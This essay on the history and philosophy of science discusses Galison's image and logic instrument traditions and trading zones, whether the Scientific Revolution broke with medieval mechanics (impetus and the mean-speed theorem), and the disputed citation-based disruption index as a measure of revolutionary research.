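If each counter fires ten times a second and the circuit's resolving time τ is a thousandth of a second, the circuit will register about 12 accidental coincidences a minute. If six particles a minute cross both counters, most of the coincidences it registers are accidental. A circuit a hundred times faster would register about one accidental coincidence every eight minutes. Physicists in this tradition therefore argued from large numbers of events and from calculations of how many would occur by chance. They later built spark chambers and wire chambers, which also locate the particle.

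| | Image tradition | Logic tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Main instruments | Cloud chamber, emulsion, bubble chamber | Geiger–Müller counter, spark chamber, wire chamber |
| Typical evidence | A detailed picture of one event | Counts of many events |
| Typical worry | The picture may show a freak event | The circuit may miss what nobody thought to look for |

Both traditions lasted through large changes of theory. Wilson photographed tracks before Bohr published his theory of the atom, and physicists still used cloud chambers after quantum mechanics replaced Bohr's theory. Physicists also kept theories while they changed instruments. They kept quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons, when they moved from emulsions to bubble chambers.

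The two traditions merged when physicists learned to make pictures electronically. In 1974 David Nygren proposed the time projection chamber, a vessel of gas in which a passing particle knocks electrons loose. An electric field pulls these electrons towards a plate at one end. The place where they land gives two coordinates, and their time of arrival t gives the third, because they drift at a known speed v:

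z = vt

For example, electrons that travel at 5 centimetres per microsecond and arrive after 10 microseconds started 50 centimetres away. A computer can use many such pulses to draw the whole track in three dimensions. Physicists could now get both detailed pictures and large numbers of events from the same instrument.

The change in instruments is no easier to date than a change in theory. The contributors to the symposium give different dates for the merger of the traditions. Galison puts it in the last quarter of the twentieth century, David Gooding sees the traditions beginning to converge by the 1960s, and Harry Marks and Alan Chalmers place the merger in the 1980s. They can all be right, because physicists spent years developing electronic images before large experiments relied on them.

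The merger also happened close in time to an important change in theory. In November 1974 two groups announced a new particle, now called the J/psi, which persuaded many physicists that quarks are real. One of the groups, at Stanford, used a detector that surrounded the point of collision and a computer that reconstructed the tracks. Galison can accept this, since he says that breaks may sometimes happen at the same time. His scheme therefore predicts little about any particular period, but to refute a general claim that theory and instruments change together, he only needs to show that they can change separately.

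### How physicists cooperate without sharing a vocabulary

Galison soon saw a problem with his wall. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers attended different meetings and read different journals, and they often disagreed about which particles existed and what counted as proof. They might therefore be unable to understand one another even when working at the same time, just as Kuhn had said of scientists on opposite sides of a revolution. Continuity in one layer would then not help people in another. Galison later recalled that he had wanted a New England stone wall and ended up with "fragile, delaminating plywood".

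Galison found a solution in anthropologists' studies of trade. In the Cauca Valley of Colombia, some peasants believed that a banknote secretly baptised in place of a child would return to its owner and bring other notes with it. Local landowners saw money as neutral capital. The two groups could still agree on the price of eggs. Galison used the term "trading zone" for a setting in which people with different beliefs agree on such limited exchanges.

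In physics, his example is the mass of a fast electron, which Kuhn and Feyerabend had used to show that supporters of different theories cannot compare them directly. Max Abraham thought the electron was a rigid sphere whose mass came entirely from its electromagnetic field. Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved through the ether. Einstein derived its behaviour from new ideas about space and time, without any theory of what an electron is made of.

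The experimenters Walter Kaufmann and Alfred Bucherer deflected fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields and recorded where they struck a photographic plate. From the deflections, they could calculate an electron's transverse mass, the sideways force on it divided by its sideways acceleration. For Lorentz and Einstein, an electron with mass m₀ at rest has at speed v a transverse mass of:

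m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²)

Abraham's formula gives smaller values:

| Speed as a fraction of light's | Abraham: m/m₀ | Lorentz and Einstein: m/m₀ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.120 | 1.155 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1.816 | 2.294 | 26% |

Kuhn wrote that physicists could measure Newton's and Einstein's masses in the same way only at low speeds. But the theories give almost the same answer at low speeds, so physicists had to use fast electrons to choose between them. All the theorists accepted that Kaufmann's experiments were relevant. When his results seemed to favour Abraham's theory, Lorentz said that he would have to abandon his hypothesis, while Einstein doubted that the experiment was accurate enough.

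Galison concludes that the physicists agreed on what a mark on the plate would count as evidence for, without translating one theory into another or switching rapidly between them. He probably goes too far in finding no sign that Lorentz could work from Einstein's starting point, since Lorentz's later lectures explained relativity clearly. But the physicists could agree on the test without that ability.

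Lorentz and Einstein disagreed completely about the ether, but their formulas were the same, so no measurement of this kind could decide between them. This matters for Kuhn because the experiments could help physicists reject Abraham's electron, but physicists had to settle the change in the concepts of space and time on other grounds.

### Radar at MIT

During the Second World War, physicists and engineers had to develop a common way of working. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in late 1940 to develop radar and employed 3,900 people by the end of the war. At first, physicists and electrical engineers sat side by side in one room. They had to calculate how microwaves would travel through metal pipes and the junctions between them.

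Ordinary circuit theory was no use for this. Engineers could treat a component as a single object if it was much smaller than the wavelength λ, which depends on the frequency f:

λ = c/f

A common frequency for radio is a million cycles a second, which gives a wavelength of 300 metres. Some wartime radar sets used three billion cycles a second, which shortens the wavelength to 10 centimetres, about the size of the components. Physicists could in principle use Maxwell's equations to calculate the fields inside each pipe, but the shapes were complicated and the engineers kept changing them.

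The theoretical physicist Julian Schwinger and his colleagues combined the two approaches. They used Maxwell's equations to calculate how a junction would affect the waves entering and leaving it. Then they replaced the junction with an imaginary circuit of ordinary components that had the same effect. An engineer could use this circuit without knowing anything about the fields inside the junction.

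Galison compares the result to a pidgin, a simplified language that two groups create to trade. The concepts came mainly from the physicists and the rules for combining them from the engineers. After the war, students learned microwave physics as a subject of its own. Galison compares them to children who grow up speaking a pidgin, which then develops into a full language, or creole.

Work on radar also affected theory. Calculations in quantum electrodynamics gave infinite answers when physicists included processes at arbitrarily high energies. In 1947 Schwinger put the effects of these unknown processes into a few quantities that experimenters could measure, such as the electron's mass and charge. He had treated the inside of a microwave junction in much the same way, and later said that radar had led him to the idea. Physicists could also reach these results without working on radar, since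 Richard Feynman reached equivalent ones after spending the war on the atomic bomb.

A later example shows how far two groups can differ and still work together. In the early 1960s James Bjorken and Sidney Drell planned one book on quantum field theory but wrote two. The volume for experimenters uses the symbol ψ for the state of a single particle, while the volume for theorists uses it for an operator that can create and destroy particles at every point in space and time. Readers of either volume can calculate how often light will scatter from an electron, and they will get the same answer in the cases both books cover.

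If Galison is right, theorists and experimenters can test a theory together without meaning the same things by their words. This weakens one argument for the claim that theories, experiments and instruments change at the same time. That argument holds that experimenters must share the theorists' new concepts before they can do anything useful with the new theory.

### What remains of a revolution?

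Galison denies that theories, experiments and instruments all change together, but he does not think that science develops smoothly. Experiment and instruments have their own breaks, and he agrees with the antipositivists that no set of observations survives every change of theory. He suggests that some practice may continue through each change, though not necessarily the same one each time, whereas the positivists wanted a single practice that continued through all of them. For example, spectroscopy might connect physicists before and after one revolution, and bubble chambers might connect them across the next.

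This is compatible with Kuhn's claim that revolutionary science differs in kind from normal science. Even if theorists replace their framework abruptly while experimenters only improve their methods, the first change may still differ in kind from the second. The claim that normal and revolutionary science occur in separate periods does not hold for physics as a whole, but Kuhn meant it only for a single specialty.

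Kuhn could answer that theorists and experimenters are separate communities. Galison himself identifies them by their journals, meetings and exchanges of drafts, much as Kuhn had recommended. Quantum mechanics would then have been a revolution for theorists but not for the people who measured spectra.

Kuhn would have to give up part of his original idea under this answer, that a paradigm is a package including both theory and instruments. If theorists are responsible for the laws and engineers for the instruments, no single group has the whole package. A historian who calls an episode revolutionary must also say whether the revolution was in theory, experiment or instruments.

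### Did Galison divide physics too neatly?

In the symposium, the historian Jeff Hughes argued that Galison had exaggerated the contrast between images and logic. In 1932–33 Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini connected counters to a cloud chamber so that it took a picture when the counters detected a particle. Physicists used this hybrid widely in the 1930s and 1940s, yet Galison gives it only a short paragraph. Hughes admits that the counters may not have supplied the counts directly. The instrument shows that the image and logic traditions were in contact long before the 1970s. It doesn't weaken Galison's case against simultaneous change, because its builders did not need a new theory to combine the two techniques.

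Hughes's complaint about hindsight is more serious. He pointed out that in 1919 nobody in Cambridge's Cavendish Laboratory could have known that the cloud chamber would be so productive. It was one of several instruments in a research programme, and physicists judged each against the others. In Blackett's 1924 study, for example, only eight of about 400,000 tracks showed a nucleus breaking up, and experimenters elsewhere had reported conflicting results. A historian who follows only the successful instruments, and not the abandoned ones, may find more continuity than the physicists experienced.

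Hughes also thought that Galison stressed how much instruments depended on circumstances for their development, yet treated particles as if they had been waiting to be found. In *Author's Response*, Galison (1999) replied that his subject was how physicists came to trust certain methods, not how they settled disputes about particular particles. He argued that the outcome of a dispute over a particle such as the Z boson depended on deeply established methods and theories, so it could not have gone either way. His reply explains his choice of subject but does not answer the charge that he selected instruments with hindsight.

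Galison admitted in 1988 that his picture could have more than three layers and that it barely showed how the layers affect one another. Computer simulation is a good candidate for a fourth. Wartime and postwar weapons designers developed the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer uses random numbers to imitate a process such as the movement of neutrons through a bomb. The method helped with problems too complicated for theory and too remote for experiment. Galison describes simulation as another trading zone, where people from very different fields could work together, though neither theorists nor experimenters fully accepted the simulation specialists as their own. The division into three layers therefore describes twentieth-century physics, and other periods may need a different number.

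### Does the scheme fit other sciences?

Galison took his examples from physics because he knew it best and because physicists train separately as theorists or experimenters. He acknowledged that few microbiologists divide themselves this way, but he thought microbiology still had separate traditions of theory, experiment and instruments, with the same people working in all three.

The philosopher Alan Chalmers asked whether there was anything new about the division of labour in particle physics. His example was the formula for water. Eight grams of oxygen combine with one gram of hydrogen, but a chemist cannot work out from this ratio alone how many atoms are involved. An oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom if water is HO, and sixteen times as much if it is H₂O. Amedeo Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules favoured H₂O, because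 two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen. By 1858 Stanislao Cannizzaro could derive a consistent set of formulas from the hypothesis, but chemists also relied on evidence from organic chemistry and from the physics of gases. Chalmers suspected that historians would find trading zones among these nineteenth-century specialists too.

Galison then asked whether the scheme still applies when the specialists are not separate people, as with James Clerk Maxwell, who worked both as a mathematician and with experimenters. He answered that it does, but only if the two kinds of work are partly independent. This condition is reasonable, but it makes the scheme harder to test, because historians can no longer rely on separate journals and meetings to identify the layers.

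Methods in biology can change without a change in theory. The polymerase chain reaction, invented in 1983, lets biologists copy a chosen stretch of DNA by doubling it repeatedly. Thirty rounds can turn one copy into about a billion. The technique changed daily work in many laboratories within a few years but left the theory of heredity as it was. This change did not require a separate profession of instrument makers.

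Chalmers also asked whether the arrow of time in Galison's diagram points towards progress, since people who trade need not have a common aim. Galison replied that each group has its own measure of progress. Accelerator builders look for higher energies, theorists for fewer fundamental entities, and experimenters for more data or smaller distances. Physicists can connect their work to that of earlier generations through the practices and meanings they share with the generations closest to them, but the connection weakens as the gap in time grows. Galison thought historians could find many shared meanings between medieval mechanics and Galileo's, and between Galileo's and that of the mid-nineteenth century. He saw no use in looking for them between the medieval philosopher William of Ockham and Wilhelm Ostwald, a chemist born in 1853.

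## Was the Scientific Revolution a break with the Middle Ages?

Galison thought historians could find many meanings shared by medieval mechanics and Galileo's. Other historians have put the greatest break in the history of science between the two. In 1949 the British historian Herbert Butterfield wrote that the Scientific Revolution, which ran from Copernicus to Newton, "outshines everything since the rise of Christianity". It supposedly changed the whole study of nature, while Kuhn's revolutions usually take place within one specialty, but if any change in science was a sharp break, this one should have been.

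Historians have disagreed for a century about whether the Scientific Revolution broke with the Middle Ages. In *The Origins of Modern Science* (1956), an article that shares its title with Butterfield's book, the philosopher and historian Alexandre Koyré observed that neither side seemed able to convince the other. He thought they disagreed less about the facts than about what modern science essentially is, so one side saw a difference in degree and the other a difference in kind.

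### What Duhem found in Paris

Until 1903 Pierre Duhem believed, like most scholars of his time, that the Middle Ages had produced no science. In October of that year he published the first instalment of a history of statics, which skipped from Aristotle to Leonardo da Vinci. According to *The 'Pierre Duhem Thesis'* (Patapievici 2015), he missed the January issue, telling his editor that he had more to read. After following up a reference to Jordanus de Nemore, a forgotten writer on weights, he went back to the thirteenth century in his April instalment. He spent the rest of his life on medieval science and came to believe that modern mechanics had grown out of it through a long series of barely noticeable improvements.

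His main evidence came from the University of Paris in the fourteenth century. Aristotle had held that whatever moves a body must touch it, so the air has to push an arrow along after it leaves the bow. Jean Buridan, a master at Paris, argued instead that the thrower gives a projectile an impetus, which carries it on until air resistance and weight use it up. Impetus was greater in a faster body and in one with more matter:

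impetus ∝ quantity of matter × speed

A perfectly centred millstone that met no friction would therefore turn for ever. Buridan suggested that God had given the heavenly spheres such an impetus at the creation and had not needed to push them since. His suggestion applied the same mechanics to the heavens and the earth, which Aristotle had kept apart.

Duhem also dated the birth of modern science to 1277, when the bishop of Paris condemned a list of propositions, including the claims that God could not create several worlds and could not move the universe in a straight line, since this would leave a vacuum behind. Scholars could then discuss motion in a vacuum without absurdity, although Aristotle had ruled it out. Koyré rejected the date because he thought the two ideas were absurd and had arisen in theology. Powrie (2010), in *Duhem, Pierre*, calls Duhem's claim the least securely defended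 part of his work, because he let his pride as a Catholic and a Frenchman shape his account. But the historian Edward Grant has shown that the condemnation did matter for medieval cosmology.

Duhem kept the idea of a break but moved it back to the Middle Ages. In a 1911 encyclopedia article (reproduced by New Advent), he wrote that scholars had undermined all the essential principles of Aristotle's physics between 1277 and 1377, and he called this a "revolution". Stoffel finds the concept surprisingly prominent in Duhem's work, since Duhem is known for emphasizing continuity. Kuhn also found a new paradigm in the fourteenth century, the theory of impetus. In *Structure* he argued that Galileo could see a swinging weight as a pendulum because he had learned this theory.

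### Is impetus the same as inertia?

From the 1940s on, Anneliese Maier, a German historian who studied medieval manuscripts in Rome, corrected Duhem's account of impetus. Impetus is a cause that pushes a body from inside, so Buridan still accepted Aristotle's principle that anything in motion needs a mover. In Newton's mechanics, only a change in motion has a cause, so a body moving steadily in a straight line needs no mover. Impetus also keeps Buridan's millstone turning in a circle, whereas a planet with only inertia would fly off in a straight line.

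Duhem made other careless comparisons with impetus. He wrote that it played exactly the role of Descartes's quantity of motion and also of Leibniz's *vis viva*. But quantity of motion is proportional to a body's speed, while *vis viva* is proportional to the square of its speed. By Duhem's own account, Buridan's impetus is proportional to speed, like quantity of motion.

William of Ockham seems closer to Newton, because he denied that a moving body needs any force, internal or external. But he reasoned that motion is nothing more than the body's being in different places, so it is not a new effect and needs no cause. Koyré objected that for Descartes, motion is a state opposed to rest, and putting a body into that state does require a cause. Maier thought scholars could have developed Ockham's view into the modern one, but Koyré replied that none of Ockham's many pupils had tried.

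Maier's correction still places part of the break before the seventeenth century. She thought Thomas Bradwardine, a fourteenth-century mathematician at Oxford, had almost wanted to write the *Principia* of his time. In her view, scholars like him failed to arrive at an exact science because they thought exact measurement was impossible and would not settle for approximations.

### Did modern science inherit its method?

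Alistair Crombie made a different case for continuity in 1953. He argued that Robert Grosseteste, a thirteenth-century bishop of Lincoln, had worked out the experimental method that Galileo and Newton later used. According to Crombie, Grosseteste's method had three steps:

1. Resolution: break a complex effect down into simpler elements to find its possible causes.
2. Composition: deduce from each possible cause what else should happen.
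3. Verification and falsification: use experience to eliminate the false causes.

Crombie accepted that the seventeenth century brought better instruments and systematic measurement, but he saw these as advances in existing practices. He thought the century's outstanding original contribution was to combine experiment with a new kind of mathematics, but that the logical structure of experimental science stayed basically the same. Koyré, by contrast, considered the change from qualities to quantities a difference in kind.

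Koyré did not dispute that Grosseteste had described such a method. He argued that methods matter little, since Grosseteste's led to no significant discovery even in optics. Grosseteste's explanation for why some animals have horns was that they do not have teeth in both jaws. Koyré also found it paradoxical that an Aristotelian method should produce an anti-Aristotelian physics after a century without results. This is a good argument against Crombie's claim that the method created modern science, but it leaves open the weaker claim that Galileo needed the method along with other things medieval scholars lacked.

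Duhem might not have welcomed Crombie's support. *Christopher Clavius and the Classification of Sciences* (1990) argues that Duhem expected continuity only in physical theories, and thought that methods and metaphysics fluctuated constantly. Grant made a third case, for continuity of institutions. He argued that seventeenth-century science depended on the medieval translations of Greek and Arabic works, on the universities, and on theologians trained in natural philosophy. A university can survive a complete change in its members' beliefs, so Grant could defend medieval foundations and still accept that a revolution followed.

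### The case for a break

Koyré thought the break was in metaphysics. Medieval scholars used mathematics in astronomy and optics, but in physics they looked for the natures and causes of things. Galileo was convinced that nature is fundamentally mathematical. He could therefore reason from things nobody had observed, such as a perfectly smooth plane or a body alone in empty space, and treat real bodies as imperfect cases of them. In Koyré's view, Galileo's conviction came from Plato and determined which experiments were worth doing.

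If Duhem expected metaphysics to fluctuate, he could have accepted Koyré's break in metaphysics and still held that theories of motion developed continuously. He and Koyré would then disagree about whether a change in metaphysics also transforms those theories.

The British historian David Wootton revived the idea of a heroic revolution in *The Invention of Science* (2015). He dates it from 1572, when Tycho Brahe observed a new star, to 1704, when Newton published the *Opticks*. Part of his evidence is that words such as "discovery", "fact" and "experiment" acquired their modern uses around this period. This is good evidence that people had begun to talk about such things routinely, but weaker evidence that the practices were new. In 1269 Petrus Peregrinus described careful experiments with magnets, and even Koyré called him a real experimenter, though the only one of his time.

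### The mean-speed theorem

The rule now called the mean-speed theorem is one piece of mathematics that the seventeenth century inherited from the Middle Ages. William Heytesbury, a logician at Merton College, Oxford, formulated it in the 1330s. According to the theorem, a body whose speed changes uniformly covers the same distance as it would if it moved for the same time at the speed it has at the middle instant.

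Suppose a body starts from rest and reaches speed v after time t, gaining speed at a constant rate a. At the middle instant its speed is v/2. At a time x before the middle its speed is v/2 − ax, and at a time x after the middle it is v/2 + ax. These two speeds average v/2, and every instant in the first half has such a partner in the second. The whole distance s is therefore the same as if the body had moved at v/2 throughout:

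s = ½vt

A body that reaches 20 metres per second after two seconds, for example, has travelled 20 metres. Since v = at, the distance also grows with the square of the time:

s = ½at²

Nicole Oresme, who taught in Paris, proved the theorem with a figure in about 1350. He drew time along the base and speed as height, so that area represents distance:

```
  v                   C
                    / |
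                  /   |
                /     |
 v/2  D-------F-------E
      |     /         |
      |   /           |
      | /             |
  0   A---------------B
      0     time      t
```

The triangle ABC represents the accelerating body, and the rectangle ABED represents a body moving steadily at v/2. The two shapes differ only in the small triangles ADF, which is part of the rectangle, and CEF, which is part of the large triangle. These small triangles are equal, so the two bodies cover the same distance. The figure also shows that the accelerating body covers a quarter of the distance in the first half of the time and three-quarters in the second. If one divides the time into more equal parts, the successive distances are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7, and so on.

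Oresme's figure applied to any quality that varies, including heat and whiteness. Galileo Unbound's *The Oxford Scholars* points out that Heytesbury was interested in the logical puzzles called sophisms, not in how things in nature move. Duhem dismissed such exercises as logical acrobatics. The historian John Murdoch, one of Duhem's harshest critics, thought Duhem had missed the main scientific novelty of the fourteenth century, which was reasoning about imaginary cases.

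### From the theorem to falling bodies

To turn the theorem into a law of nature, someone had to claim that falling bodies gain speed uniformly in time. Albert of Saxony, another Paris master, wrote that their speed must be proportional either to the time elapsed or to the distance fallen. A stone that has fallen four metres moves twice as fast as it did after one metre if speed is proportional to time, but four times as fast if it is proportional to distance.

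The second law cannot be right for a stone that starts from rest. Under that law, a stone falling two metres would move twice as fast at each stage as one falling a single metre, so both falls would take the same time. Norton and Roberts, in *Galileo's Refutation of the Speed-Distance Law of Fall Rehabilitated*, explain that Galileo saw this but missed that the time would have to be infinite. With k as a constant and s₀ as the distance already fallen at the start, the law gives:

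s = s₀eᵏᵗ

For a stone that has not yet fallen any distance, s₀ is zero and s stays zero, so the stone never begins to move.

Science Borealis' *Exploring the history of the math of motion* credits Domingo de Soto, a Spanish Dominican, with the first known statement that falling bodies accelerate uniformly, made in about 1550. He added that one could calculate how far they fall with the mean-speed theorem. De Soto wrote two centuries after Oresme and did not explain how he knew this, and Koyré called him an enigma.

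Duhem suggested that Galileo learned of the law from de Soto. Physics Today's *Domingo de Soto, early dynamics theorist* considers it likely that Galileo knew the passage, since de Soto's book went through eight editions between 1551 and 1613. Wallace (1990), in *Duhem and Koyré on Domingo de Soto*, traces a possible route through the Jesuits. Francisco Toletus studied under de Soto at Salamanca and taught natural philosophy at the Jesuit college in Rome in 1560. His successors there remained interested in the Oxford and Paris mathematics of motion. Around 1590 Galileo based some early notebooks on their lectures, and he mentioned de Soto twice. Around 1604 he discussed motion with the Jesuit Eudaemon, who had taught at the college.

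Patapievici goes too far in claiming that Wallace confirmed Duhem entirely. Wallace shows that Galileo could have learned of de Soto's law, but the two mentions of de Soto are in a treatise on the elements. More seriously, Galileo still thought that speed grew with distance when he wrote to Paolo Sarpi in 1604, so if he had read de Soto on falling bodies, he had not been persuaded.

People who repeated de Soto's law may not have seen how it differed from the distance law. Wallace quotes Luis de Cerqueira, who said in lectures at Coimbra in 1582 that falling bodies accelerate uniformly with respect to time. His reason, that they move faster the further they are from their starting point, fits the distance law just as well.

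Galileo eventually adopted the right law and published it in *Two New Sciences* (1638), with a figure much like Oresme's. He also described testing it by rolling a ball down a groove with a gentle slope, so that it accelerated slowly enough to time. He measured the time by weighing the water that ran out of a vessel, and reported that the distance was proportional to the square of the time. Koyré thought Galileo owed his fame as an experimenter more to later historians than to his own work. But in 1961 the historian Thomas Settle repeated the experiment with simple equipment and found that it worked well. Stillman Drake later published notes from Galileo's manuscripts that seem to record measurements of motion.

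### One set of facts, several histories

A historian can describe the same three centuries as continuous or broken, depending on what the historian follows:

| What the historian follows | Main steps | How the change looks |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematics | Heytesbury in the 1330s, Oresme in about 1350, Galileo in 1638 | Continuous, with the same theorem and nearly the same figure |
| Its application to falling bodies | De Soto in about 1550, Galileo after 1604 | A late step that others repeated without testing |
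| Experiments on the law | Galileo, in the early seventeenth century | A break, with no known test before him |

Koyré was therefore largely right that the disagreement is about what modern science is. Modern science began in Oxford and Paris if it is the mathematical description of motion, but with Galileo and his contemporaries if it is the practice of testing such descriptions by measurement. One would also expect these different starting points if theory, experiment and instruments change at different times.

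Historians have made progress on the factual parts of the dispute. Duhem showed that medieval mechanics existed, Maier showed that impetus was not inertia, and Settle showed that Galileo's experiment was feasible. A copy of de Soto's book with Galileo's notes beside the passage on falling bodies would confirm the link Duhem proposed, but it would not settle whether testing the law was a further refinement or a new kind of activity.

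Whether historians find a break depends as much on the timescale they choose as on the subject. Nye reports that recent histories of science study times and places in fine detail and mostly find gradual change. This is partly expected, because a historian who follows someone's letters from month to month will nearly always find a reason for each step in the one before.

Whether the Scientific Revolution looks like a break can depend on the timescale. Suppose that in 1540 one person in Europe was comparing measurements of motion with a mathematical law, and that the number of people doing so doubled every 20 years. Growth of about 3.5 per cent a year would be too slow for anyone to notice a revolution, while a historian who compared only 1540 with 1700, when there would be 256 such people, would see a new kind of science, and both descriptions would be correct. A break that did not depend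 on the timescale would appear as a sudden change in the growth rate, which historians could look for if they first agreed on what to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most historians and philosophers think scientific development sped up noticeably in this period, which is compatible with either a sudden change or a slow one.

Many historians have stopped asking the question in its original form. Steven Shapin began his 1996 book with the sentence "There was no such thing as the Scientific Revolution". He meant that no single event had changed theories, methods, instruments and institutions together, though he still thought the period's changes deserved a book. Many other historians now use "the Scientific Revolution" as the name of a topic, which they divide into smaller developments. Even so, Schuster (2012), in *Beyond Duhem and Crombie*, thought it worth asking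 what historians can still use from the older histories of continuity.

Others have questioned the focus on Europe. Omodeo notes that historians generally assumed the revolution must have happened in early modern Europe. Yet Copernicus's model of the moon's motion is mathematically the same as one that Ibn al-Shatir devised in Damascus in the fourteenth century. The same work can therefore look like both a break with European tradition and a continuation of an Islamic one.

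Kuhn later counted a change as revolutionary if scientists had to redraw the categories into which they sort things, however long that took. For Aristotle, a falling stone moves naturally and a thrown stone moves by force. Newton put both under the same laws and classed steady motion in a straight line with rest. The two classifications conflict, so Aristotle's physics and Newton's differ in kind. But people loosened the old classification gradually. Wallace found that Jesuits in Rome around 1590 were already discussing a motion that was neither natural nor forced and could last for ever.

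## Can the novelty of research be measured, and is there a gap in the scale?

If normal and revolutionary research are as distinct as the swans and geese in Kuhn's example, a good measure of novelty should sort scientific papers into two clusters with few papers between them. Researchers have scored tens of millions of papers, mostly by what they cite and who cites them. The scores do not show such a gap, but they probably do not measure what Kuhn meant by a revolution.

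### Counting who cites whom

The best-known measure is the disruption index, or CD index (for "consolidating" and "disruptive"), which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. It rests on the idea that when a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors cite the paper without citing the work it built on. For any paper, let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references. Let B be the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite at least one reference but not the paper. Then:

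CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that within five years, six papers cite only the new paper, two cite it along with its references, and four cite only the references:

CD = (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 4) = 0.33

Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that a paper can get the same score from only three later papers, if two cite it without citing its references and one cites both. The index therefore ignores how much influence a paper had.

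In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk calculated the index for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010, using the citations each received in its first five years. Watson and Crick's paper on DNA scored 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, who used existing theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scored −0.22, although it also led to a Nobel Prize. The average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant, so they became a smaller share of a growing literature.

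### Did the scores really fall?

The index can be misleading when a paper has no recorded references. In the example above, if a database had lost the paper's reference list, B and R would be zero and all eight papers that cite it would count towards F. The score would jump from 0.33 to 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 in the 2023 data. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the published histogram, but they still counted towards the averages. In SciSciNet, a free database the team used for comparison, 97 per cent of such papers had no recorded references. The team looked up 100 of these and found that 93 had references. Missing references are more common among older papers, so the average score falls as the records improve. Without the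 papers that score 1, the decline in the average almost disappears.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that SciSciNet has about three times as many papers without references as their data, partly because it includes editorials and news items. When they controlled for papers without references, they still found a fall of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They compare this to the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel Prize-winning one (0.131). This is a good answer to the claim that the whole decline is an artefact, but 0.082 is only about a fifth of the falls they first reported. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one also adjusts for other changes in how scientists cite.

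Longer reference lists create a separate problem. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. As authors cite more, R grows, because more papers cite something on any given reference list. If R in the example rises from 4 to 32, the score falls from 0.33 to 0.10, even though people cite the paper itself exactly as before. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, tested this on a journal that published some articles in a longer, online-only format. The longer articles averaged 39 per cent more references and had scores closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference in scores. In 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, Petersen's team found only a negligible trend once they controlled for such factors. Park and his co-authors object that this period came after the steepest decline.

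*Nature* published Holst's criticism and a reply from Park's team on 12 August 2026, and the two sides still disagree. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, says that correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline. The title of the published criticism says only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says the decline is still large, and The Economist concluded that the question remains open.

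Park's side can also point to many other studies. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Park, Leahey and Funk, lists 105 of them, most of which report a decline. Many use some version of the same index, so they may agree because they share its bias. Those that don't use citations, such as studies of product designs and Japanese woodblock prints, avoid that problem but provide little evidence about science. Disruption scores most likely did fall somewhat, but by much less than the 2023 paper suggested.

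### The second peak

The spread of the scores matters more for Kuhn's distinction than the trend in their average. When Holst's team corrected the histogram, it had two peaks, a large one near 0 and a smaller one at 1 that contained about 4 per cent of the papers. Someone looking for two kinds of science could easily mistake the papers in the second peak for revolutionary ones. *Dimensions* (2023) found that scores in several databases are concentrated around 0, and that one collection had many more high scores mainly because it contained 13 million publications without references.

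Some papers listed without references really have none. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity cites no earlier papers, so it would score 1 whatever later physicists thought of it. That score would reflect Einstein's citation habits, and an unimportant paper without references would also score 1 as long as someone cited it.

Without such papers, the distribution has one sharp peak and long, thin tails. In Petersen's sample, which includes only papers with 10 to 200 references, the standard deviation is less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The absence of a second cluster in these data is some evidence against there being two kinds of research, but it is weaker than it looks because longer reference lists push all scores towards zero.

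Revolutions may also be too rare to produce a second peak. Suppose the scores of normal and revolutionary papers follow bell curves of the same width, but revolutionary papers have a higher average. If the two groups were equally large, two peaks would appear once the averages were more than two standard deviations apart. But if only one paper in a thousand is revolutionary, there is still a single peak at four standard deviations. At five, a second peak appears, about a thousandth as high as the first. A histogram with one peak therefore doesn't rule out a difference in kind.

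### Do high scores go to revolutionary papers?

A smooth distribution counts against Kuhn only if the scores measure changes of framework, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Larrègue and Gingras looked at scores by country in another team's data and found that Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest, with 57.5 and 56 per cent of their papers scoring above zero, compared with 26.9 per cent for China. They suggest that the index may reflect local citation habits, such as citing national references in place of internationally known ones. In the social sciences, Jens Newig and his co-authors concluded that high scores usually come from things like relabelled ideas and missing citations, according to *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026).

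Reviews of earlier work can also score highly, because readers often cite a review instead of the papers it covers. This raises F even if the review doesn't change the field's ideas. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found that disruption scores are associated with scores on another index that tends to rank reviews highly.

Even the standard example of a disruptive paper is doubtful. Park and his colleagues attribute Watson and Crick's high score to the double helix superseding Linus Pauling's triple helix. But Pauling had published that model only two months earlier, so it was a failed rival rather than an established framework. By contrast, David Baltimore's 1970 paper scored −0.55. It reported that some viruses contain an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, which most biologists had thought did not happen. Later authors probably cited his paper together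 with the work it built on because both remained useful, which can happen even when a discovery overturns a common belief.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, checked the index against six lists of important papers. For each list, they calculated the chance that a paper on it scores higher than a randomly chosen paper from outside the lists. A useless index would give 50 per cent. They also tested a revised index, which compares a paper with its references one at a time and averages the results.

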